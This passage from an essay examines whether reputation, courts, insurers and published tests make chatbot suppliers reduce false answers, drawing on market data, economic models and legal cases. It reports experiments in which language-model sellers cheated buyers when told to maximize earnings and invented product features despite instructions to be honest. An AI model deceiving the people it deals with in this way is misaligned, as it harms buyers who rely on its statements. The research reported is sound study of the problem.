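| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

These figures don't show that people were leaving ChatGPT. Dividing each number of users by the corresponding share gives about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so Sensor Tower seems to add up the users of every assistant and count somebody who uses two of them twice. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini too, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67% even though nobody has left. ChatGPT's monthly users grew by about 36% while its share was falling, from 810 million in November 2025 to 1.1 billion in May 2026.

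People may still have used it less, or chosen a competitor for their more important questions. But observers' explanations for the competitors' gains had little to do with false answers. John attributed Gemini's growth to its integration with other Google products, and Mehta attributed Claude's to productivity.

Test results also fit poorly with the idea that users seek out the most reliable model. On Artificial Analysis's recall test, a version of Grok had the lowest hallucination rate of 26 models, at 22%, according to the Stanford report. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google had made the standard model in the Gemini app in December 2025, had the second highest, at 92%. Yet Gemini was gaining far more users than Grok. The comparison is imperfect, because the test turns off web search and this rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Few users would have known about the difference in rates,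 so few could have switched because of it.

Users can also switch chatbots quickly for reasons other than unreliability. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude without restrictions, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used Sensor Tower data to report that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app rankings, and on March 2 Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

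The effect on ChatGPT's total use was much smaller. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday, but some of the fall was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Compared with the previous week, the decline was 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. ChatGPT still had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so Claude could grow a great deal by taking a small fraction of them.

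The dispute shows that many people will delete a chatbot overnight if they object to something its supplier has done. None of the factual failures described here produced a comparable reaction among users. An Italian commentator quoted by John concluded that a brand's ethical and political choices matter as much as its features, but that goes too far, because ChatGPT had been losing market share for over a year before the dispute.

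One explanation is that people care more about the military use of AI than about wrong answers. Another is that the dispute gave them a clear alternative, since Anthropic had refused what OpenAI accepted. People who delete ChatGPT because it invents facts have no such alternative, because Gemini and Claude invent them too. The dispute also became public on a single weekend, whereas errors reach users one at a time and often go unnoticed. Counts of users and downloads can't separate these explanations, but a survey of why people switched could help.

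Overall quality does seem to influence users. Complaints about GPT-5 preceded slower growth for ChatGPT, and Altman's "code red" came after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. OpenAI was clearly afraid of losing customers to a better product. But a supplier can make its product better by making it faster, easier to use or better at writing code, without reducing false answers.

### What incident counts measure

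Reported AI failures have risen steeply. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the Stanford report. Until 2022 the annual number had stayed below 100. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automatically collects cases from news articles in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly figure up to then.

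More incidents don't necessarily mean less reliable systems, because people also use AI far more. Incidents in the database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT had three and a half times as many weekly users in July 2025 as in August 2024. By this comparison, incidents per user fell by more than half, but the comparison is crude because the database also covers robotaxis, facial recognition and other systems unrelated to ChatGPT.

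The counts also depend on what people report and what editors have time to add. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) listed 101 new records for August to October 2025, and his roundup for May to July 2026 listed 148. He warned against treating the clusters in the later batch as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many of its records came from Kosovo because he noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then searched for earlier cases. Others described old events, including a wrongful arrest from 2021.

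News coverage can distort the numbers in either direction. Journalists may report more AI failures because readers have become interested in them, or ignore failures that have become routine. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but make up a smaller share of all news about AI. Its total of about 17,000 by September 2026 also includes "hazards", events that could lead to harm. One is a speech in which the head of an Australian bank warned about job losses.

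Hallucinations are a minority of the incidents in these collections. Of the 148 new records in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political manipulation, and only 19 belonged to the group that includes invented citations and quotations. Many of the titles in that group name the lawyer, law firm or consultancy that relied on the AI, but not the chatbot. When the user takes the blame for a false answer, the supplier's reputation may not suffer.

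## When reputation can make a supplier more reliable

In the early 1980s, economists worked out when the fear of losing customers will stop a seller from supplying bad products. Customers have to notice that a product is bad, blame the seller and have somewhere better to go, and the seller has to expect enough profit from those customers to want to keep them. Chatbot suppliers meet some of these conditions better than others.

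### Why an honest seller needs a profit

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would stop a firm from promising high quality and delivering low quality if no court enforced the promise. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, a firm may cheat if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, because it would make no profit on the future sales it gives up. Honesty is more profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that the profit on future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

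Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that good products must sell for more than they cost to make. An earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives a simple formula for the price:

$$p = c + r\,(c - c_0)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a good product, $c_0$ is the cost of the worst product a seller can offer, and $r$ is the interest rate over the time between sales. Suppose a carefully checked answer costs 10 cents, a careless one costs 2 cents, and $r$ is 5%. The price must then be at least 10.4 cents. At that price, a seller who switches to careless answers makes 8.4 cents once and then has no customers, while one who stays careful makes 0.4 cents now and in every later period, which is also worth 8.4 cents today.

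The premium in this example is small because customers always discover the quality after one purchase. Shapiro's draft also covers products whose faults are hard to detect. If customers discover the true quality only with probability $d$ after each purchase, and otherwise keep their old opinion of the seller, $r$ in the formula becomes $r/d$. The premium rises from 0.4 cents to 2 cents if $d$ is 20%, and to 8 cents if $d$ is 5%.

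Klein and Leffler noted that the premium also rises if customers talk to one another less, forget what they learned, or are continually joined by newcomers who know nothing about the seller. ChatGPT has had a great many newcomers. But they thought a large firm had less to gain from cheating, because a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to buy from it too and can use the customer's warning. ChatGPT is also large enough that a user's friends and relatives are likely to use it.

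Another weakness of reputation is that it rewards good quality late. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed. A company that trains a model and sells it for months is in a somewhat similar position, although it can still update the model.

### Products that customers cannot judge

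Klein and Leffler's argument concerns products that customers can judge after using them, which economists call experience goods. Wine is a common example. Search goods, such as clothes, are easier to judge because buyers can inspect them before paying. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods, which buyers cannot judge well even after using them.

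Car repairs are the classic example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that a customer may still worry after paying the bill, because the mechanic may have charged for unnecessary work or for work that nobody did. The driver can at least tell whether the car runs. With other credence goods, such as organic food, the buyer can't tell even that much, since an organic carrot may taste like any other.

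A chatbot can be any of these, depending on the request. A user can judge a slogan by reading it, so it is much like a search good. Code is closer to an experience good, because the user can see that it is faulty when it crashes. A false statement about a drug or a tax rule is more like the carrot, because the user may act on it and never learn that it was wrong. Reputation should therefore help most with the quality of code and least with the accuracy of claims that few users check.

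Even the bill can be a credence good. Businesses often pay for a language model by the token, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this gives providers a financial reason to misreport the number of tokens, since customers know less than they do about how the model produced its answer. The paper proposes making providers share their records with a trusted auditor, so that customers don't have to catch the misreporting themselves.

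### The price of careful checking

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, applied the theory of reputation to AI. In their model, competing sellers buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them to users. Checking with effort $e$ lowers the probability of a hallucination from $h_0$ to

$$h = h_0 \exp(-\beta e)$$

where $\beta$ is how well checking works. The effort costs the seller $c(e)$ per answer, and the customer can't see whether the seller made it. If an answer contains a hallucination, however, the customer always notices and leaves for good.

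A seller who skips the checking once saves $c(e)$ but raises the probability of losing the customer by $h_0 - h$. If $V$ is the value of keeping the customer and $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, the seller will check only if

$$c(e) \le \delta\,(h_0 - h)\,V$$

The value of the customer depends on the price $p$ and on the fee $k$ that the seller pays for each answer from the language model:

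$$V = \frac{p - k - c(e)}{1 - \delta(1-h)}$$

Competition pushes the price down until the seller only just has a reason to check. Putting the two conditions together gives that price:

$$p = k + c(e)\,[1 + R], \qquad R = \frac{1-\delta(1-h)}{\delta\,(h_0-h)}$$

In their numerical example, $h_0$ is 20%, $\beta$ is 0.7, $k$ is 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.95 and $c(e)$ is $e^2/8$. With an effort of 1, the hallucination rate falls to about 9.9% and the price is about 0.36. Of this, 0.05 covers the language model and 0.125 covers the checking. The remaining 0.19 or so is profit, which gives the seller a reason to check and is larger than the cost of checking.

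The example has two kinds of user. Those with little at stake gain 1 from a right answer and lose 1.5 from a hallucination, so an answer with a 9.9% risk of hallucination is worth about 0.75 to them on average. Those with a lot at stake gain 3 or lose 10, so the same answer is worth about 1.71 to them on average, and both kinds of user would pay 0.36 for it.

Iyidogan and Ozkes proved that sellers check answers more when high-stakes users make up a larger share of the market. They concluded that fields such as law and medicine should get more careful and more expensive AI services. In their example, once such users exceed about 26% of the market, sellers also switch to a better language model, which costs 0.30 per answer and hallucinates 13% of the time before any checking. Sellers do no checking if future sales are worth nothing to them.

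All of this depends on the customer noticing every hallucination. The following extension, which is not in their paper, relaxes that assumption. Suppose the customer notices only a share $d$ of hallucinations and leaves only after noticing one. Skipping the checking then raises the probability of losing the customer by only $d(h_0-h)$, and $R$ becomes

$$R = \frac{1-\delta(1-dh)}{\delta\,d\,(h_0-h)}$$

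The table gives the price that would sustain the same effort of 1, first with the original $\delta$ and then with a more patient seller.

| Share of hallucinations noticed | Price, δ = 0.95 | Price, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 1.61 | 0.55 |

If customers notice one hallucination in 20, the price in the first column rises to about 1.6. Low-stakes users wouldn't pay that, since the answer is worth only 0.75 to them. High-stakes users would gain about 0.10 per checked answer, but they would gain 0.35 from an unchecked answer priced at 0.05. Sellers would therefore do less checking, even for the customers who need it most. The calculation assumes that customers know the true error rate even though they miss most of the errors. Customers who overestimated the answers' quality would be even less willing to pay for checking.

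The results are more encouraging in the second column, where $\delta$ is 0.99. The price at 5% is 0.55, about a third of the price in the first column. Missed errors weaken reputation mainly by delaying the loss of the customer, and a patient seller gives more weight to a later loss. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the price approaches 0.30 whatever share of errors customers notice, as long as they notice some. Someone who uses a chatbot several times a day gives the supplier a reason to be patient, because the next sale is only hours away. But $\delta$ falls if customers often leave for unrelated reasons, such as a cheaper offer.

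The numbers are invented for a simplified market, so the prices aren't estimates of what a reliable chatbot would cost. In the model, firms resell answers from language models, which they choose from a fixed menu of prices and error rates. The same reasoning should apply to the companies that train language models if their customers can't see how much effort they put into preventing errors.

### Noticing, blaming, leaving and future sales

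The share $d$ can also be defined more broadly, as the share of errors that lose the supplier a customer. That happens only if the customer notices the error, blames the supplier and then leaves, so $d$ is the product of three probabilities. If customers notice 60% of errors, blame the supplier for half of those and leave after one in six of the errors they blame on it, $d$ is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/6, or 5%. A market can therefore be in the bottom row of the table even if customers notice most errors.

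In the experiments on trust, chatbot users noticed errors in code fairly well but were poor at spotting false statements by reading them. Errors that nobody thinks to look up may be the most harmful.

Blame for a chatbot's mistakes often falls on someone other than its supplier, such as the lawyer who filed the invented citations. A business that builds a language model into its product may take the blame for the model's mistakes, but it knows which supplier to complain to. Klein and Leffler pointed out that if customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and no single firm has much reason to improve. Something similar happens when a user concludes that "AI makes things up" and trusts every chatbot a little less.

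People who want fewer false answers can use Gemini 4 Carbon, which gave far fewer of them than Claude Fable 5.1 on the recall test described earlier. But ordinary users can't easily see that difference when both models answer fluently, and Gemini 4 Carbon will invent some facts too.

Chatbot suppliers meet the last condition best, because they have a lot of future business at stake. OpenAI's losses don't change this, since the theory depends on expected profits rather than current ones, and OpenAI's investors presumably expect large profits. Competition gives dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but a price war that eliminated future profits would also remove suppliers' reason to protect their reputations.

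### Experiments with human and AI sellers

Economists have tested reputation in credence goods markets with a game that resembles a visit to a mechanic. A buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller learns which it is and chooses between a thorough treatment, which costs the seller 6 and always works, and a cheap one, which costs 2 and solves only small problems. The seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

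In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 people play versions of this game for 16 rounds. In the basic version, each buyer met one anonymous seller at a time, and players achieved only 18% of the possible gains from trade. A liability rule, which forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, raised this to 84%. A rule that made sellers charge for the treatment they had actually provided did not help (16%). Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds increased the number of trades when neither rule applied, but had little effect on the share of gains achieved.

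Without liability, language models did worse than people. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a single round as four sellers and four buyers, with 40 simulated markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Every buyer approached a seller when liability required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, but none did without liability, even when the sellers had instructions to care about fairness. Erlei also let people choose whether to buy from AI sellers. Without any rules, between 44% and 50% did, compared with 66% of people who could buy from human sellers. With liability, about 78% bought, whether the sellers were AI or human.

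A single round can't test reputation, because the seller has no future sales to lose. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) therefore used GPT-5.1 to simulate single rounds and markets lasting 16 rounds. In the single rounds, liability was again the only rule under which every buyer entered the market regardless of the sellers' instructions. Without liability, sellers told to maximize the combined earnings of both sides attracted nearly all buyers by charging less than their costs.

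Erlei and Meub left liability out of the longer markets because it had already solved the problem. They ran 15 simulations of each remaining version. The table compares their results from markets without any rules with the results for people in the 2011 experiment who could choose between sellers. "Cheating" is how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to buyers with a big problem, and "efficiency" is the share of the possible gains from trade that was realized.

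| Sellers | Cheating: anonymous, then recognizable sellers | Efficiency: anonymous, then recognizable sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73%, 64% | 13%, 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100%, 87% | 47%, 78% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own earnings | 100%, 100% | 50%, 19% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize combined earnings | 6%, 3% | 87%, 85% |

Reputation helped when the AI sellers had no stated goal and did harm when they were told to be selfish. In the markets with selfish, recognizable sellers, the four buyers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds, less than the $102 they could have earned by staying out. The buyers mostly looked for low prices and kept going back to sellers who had cheated them. The sellers' instructions affected cheating far more than reputation did.

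These results are a reason to doubt that reputation works automatically, but they don't carry over directly to chatbot suppliers. The sellers cheated on purpose, whereas a chatbot's errors are usually unintended, and its supplier chooses how much to spend on preventing them. Buyers could learn only from their own purchases, while chatbot users also have news reports, reviews and public tests. The players also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, whereas OpenAI has no known last round. In standard theory, reputation fails when the last round is known. A seller has no reason to be honest in that round, so buyers expect cheating then whatever the seller does in the round before. The seller therefore has no reason to be honest in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Because of these differences, the experiments understate how well reputation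 would work for chatbot suppliers. In another respect they overstate it, because buyers in the repeated markets saw what they had earned after every round, while a chatbot user may never learn that an answer was false.

A study from July 2026 gave sellers a public rating. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace from the real catalogs of 3,350 brands and had four language models write the product listings. Under pressure to compete, the four models invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. Other models acting as buyers usually preferred a listing with false features to an honest one for the same product.

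Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for a marketplace that could not check whether listings were true and could see only how often buyers complained. The penalty lowered a seller's star rating, and with it the seller's sales, when complaints rose above the level that an honest seller would get by mistake. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a simpler one that penalized every complaint.

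On its own, the penalty barely changed what the models wrote. Invented features became much rarer only when a seller also received a note right after its rating fell. The note told it to watch its rating and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note with the same timing, which didn't mention ratings or sales, had almost no effect.

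We can infer little about chatbot suppliers from the need for a note, because a company's managers watch its sales without a reminder. The complaints are more relevant. The penalty stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, because the marketplace then can't tell liars from honest sellers. Yang and colleagues also assumed that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less and therefore complain about them less, so they made the penalty harsher for sellers with high ratings. If chatbot users behave the same way, a supplier with a good reputation could let quality slip for some time before many users noticed.

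### What reputation can still do

Reputation can reward quality even when customers miss some errors. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, and found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. Rogerson also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality, which may be relevant to the chatbot industry, since it spends billions of dollars before making any sales.

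Businesses that buy in bulk are probably the best judges of quality. Suppose one model gets 10% of answers wrong and another gets 5% wrong. A person who checks 20 answers from each would expect two errors from the first and one from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that checks 400 answers from each would expect 40 errors and 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. The company can therefore choose a supplier by estimating error rates from a sample, without having to notice each error as it happens. It may also be deciding for thousands of employees, so the supplier has more to lose.

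Ordinary users benefit from these careful customers if both get the same product. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, sellers offer everyone the same contract, so the presence of high-stakes users leads to better answers for low-stakes users too. But a supplier could keep its most reliable model for the customers who test it, much as OpenAI gave web browsing to paying subscribers first in 2023. Careful customers also improve only what they test, so a bank that checks how well a model summarizes contracts does little for someone asking about a rash.

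Error rates fell during 2026, as one would expect if suppliers feared losing customers to more accurate rivals, but in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model sellers can improve even when reputation doesn't matter. If future sales are worth nothing, sellers stop checking answers but still compete on their choice of language model, because customers can see which one they use and how often it hallucinates. Suppliers may similarly have reduced the error rates that outsiders measure while neglecting those that nobody measures. We therefore can't tell from better results on a public test whether fear for their reputation also makes suppliers careful where customers can't see.

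In Shapiro's formula, the premium depends on how much a seller can save by cutting quality, so a minimum standard reduces it. In the example with answers that cost 10 cents, suppose a rule banned the sale of answers that cost less than 6 cents to produce. A careless supplier could then save at most 4 cents per answer instead of 8, which would halve the premium. If customers discovered the true quality only 5% of the time, the premium would fall from 8 cents per answer to 4. A minimum standard therefore helps most where customers are worst at judging quality, although it would also remove cheap, careless answers that some people are happy to use.

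## Courts, insurers and published tests

In experimental markets, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm or to answer for it before a court or regulator) protected buyers far better than reputation did. But courts have mostly imposed it on the people and companies that relied on chatbots. Few cases have cost a supplier anything, and fining a lawyer gives OpenAI or Google little reason to change a model.

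### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, filed it in March 2023 without reading any of the decisions it cited. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of those decisions because ChatGPT had made them up.

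According to the judge's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it either, but he didn't tell the court. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

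Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for bad faith, because they had stood by the decisions after others questioned them. Legal Dive reported that he considered the fine sufficient for "specific and general deterrence". OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

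The case became famous, and the programmer Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. He linked to a database in which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects decisions where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 23, 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

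The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, 1,390 of the cases are from 2026 and 944 are older. Those 944 are about a third more than the 712 he had found by the end of 2025, so the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete too.

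### Why fines did not stop the invented citations

Most of the people caught in the United States were not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in the database in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and so turn to free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison 2025). A person with one lawsuit is unlikely to have followed the news about *Mata* and doesn't risk losing a law license.

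But lawyers were also caught more often. Vaquill AI counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Growing use of AI explains part of the increase. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But use can't have grown nearly fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, as the cases did, so judges and opposing lawyers had probably also become better at spotting fakes and more willing to write about them.

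The typical fine is also small. Only 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers record a payment, and the median payment is $3,000, though the largest is $110,204. Suppose a brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, the court has a 50% chance of discovering it, and checking all the citations takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300. A $3,000 fine then costs a lawyer who doesn't check $75 per brief on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000), which is less than the cost of checking. Checking would be worthwhile only if the total penalty, including damage to the lawyer's reputation, exceeded $12,000. If a better model reduced the chance of an invented case to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $60,000. Fines may therefore give lawyers less reason to check as models improve, although there will also be fewer errors to catch.

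Few lawyers do this calculation, and many seem not to have realized they were taking a risk. One lawyer who had taken part in training sessions for a legal AI product told a court that the vendor had assured him of "safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations". Another chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he still had to pay $2,500 for using quotations that did not exist. His first correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

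Courts have become less forgiving of AI errors in legal briefs. A judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse" (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). But the judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

Charlotin credits the decline in 2026 mostly to better models and tools, not to sanctions. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives some reason to doubt this. It found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, hallucinated legal citations 6.57% of the time, significantly more often than earlier GPT-4o models. It also noted that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so judges have more to check. But GPT-5.1 came out before the large accuracy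 gains of 2026, which fit Charlotin's explanation well. Fear of sanctions may also have contributed, but it had been growing since 2023 without stopping the rise.

Courts have an advantage over most readers because opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

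### Companies that answer for a chatbot

A customer harmed by a wrong answer from a chatbot on a business's website can bring a claim against the business. Jake Moffatt brought one against Air Canada. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that travelers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

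In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also noted that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

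The case is weak evidence about large language models. Moffatt used the chatbot on November 11, 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning applies to any chatbot, because Rivers held that it made no difference which part of a company's website a false statement came from. The sum was trivial for an airline, and most customers who lose a few hundred dollars will not sue. The principle could still be expensive for a company whose chatbot gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer.

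A contract can also make a company pay for errors. Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government about a system for penalizing welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. It also agreed to repay the last installment of its fee, while the model's supplier kept its revenue.

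Other consultancies could have learned from this, but in June 2026 the same fault turned up in a KPMG report about AI, according to *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026).

Standard terms make it difficult for companies that pay for a model's errors to recover the money from its supplier. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have limited its liability to a user to the previous year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. A company's main remaining option is to switch suppliers, and how well that works depends on whether customers can compare reliability.

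### Defamation claims against suppliers

The threat of losing customers does little to protect people whom a chatbot defames, because they may never have used it. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The journalist who received the answer soon established that it was wrong and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage.

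A German court gave warnings much less weight. UTS (2026) reported that people who searched Google for two Munich publishers and the word "scam" saw an AI Overview that falsely linked the companies to scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, the judges rejected this argument because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave no sign of being unreliable.

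On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The injunction is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. The case suggests that a complaint alone may achieve little. The publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar answer, PPC Land reported.

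These decisions give suppliers different incentives. If warnings are a good defense, a supplier can reduce its legal risk by adding one and leave the error rate as it is. Otherwise, it has to make the answers more accurate or stop showing them.

Several US plaintiffs have stronger evidence of harm than Walters had. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land, customers had canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit with the state attorney general, who had never sued it. Google could therefore face a claim for lost business even though the customers believed what they read and had no complaint themselves.

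Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, settled in August 2025, and then sued Google. In July 2026 Google failed to get that suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

Even a successful claim may not make a model more accurate in general. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error message when an answer would have included his name. Such a block protects one person from defamation, but it suppresses true statements about that person and doesn't protect anyone else.

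### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers can put a price on chatbot errors before anyone sues, but many are wary of covering them. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of liability cover. Claims Journal reported that interest in AI exclusions was still growing in July 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses the chatbot, which may make the company more careful or persuade it not to use a chatbot for risky work.

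Insurance priced on a chatbot's error rate could reward accuracy. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, 2% are wrong, and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 claim. The expected cost of claims is $10,000 a year. If the company switches to a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the cost falls to $5,000. An insurer that measures the error rate can pass that saving on through a lower premium, which gives the company an incentive to switch that it would not get from an insurer charging every chatbot user the same.

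In 2025 Armilla, a startup that assesses AI systems, began offering cover of roughly this kind through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It does not cover the errors a system was already making, so a chatbot whose accuracy stays at 80% would never trigger a payment, although the insurer could charge more to cover it or refuse to. The market is new, and there is little evidence so far that it has affected any supplier's error rate.

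### Whether buyers and suppliers respond to tests

Published tests let customers compare products before buying, which can help those who would never notice the errors themselves. The clearest response by suppliers came from makers of legal research tools, after Stanford researchers tested several leading products in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they searched legal databases for their answers.

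*Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (Charlotin, LLRX, 2026) uses archived web pages to compare vendors' advertising before and after the test. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations in a blog post. It later retitled the post to promise "trustworthy" ones and deleted the opening paragraph that made the original claim. Other vendors dropped or softened similar claims, and several adopted the phrase "trust but verify". Harvey, which seems never to have promised perfection, published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

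Better advertising doesn't make the product better, and "trust but verify" also makes the lawyer responsible for checking. Courts hold lawyers responsible too. A lawyer who had relied on the LexisNexis promise cited it in his defense and was still fined $3,500. Charlotin thinks legal tools have become much more accurate since the test and calls people who still cite its results against vendors "foolish". But a lawyer sanctioned by a US appeals court in April 2026 had used CoCounsel, which is made by Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner. According to Vaquill AI, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

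General chatbot suppliers also advertise accuracy. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said that with web search turned on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI presumably published the figure because it thought customers cared about accuracy. But it chose the test and compared GPT-5 with its own older models, so the figure didn't help customers choose between ChatGPT and Gemini.

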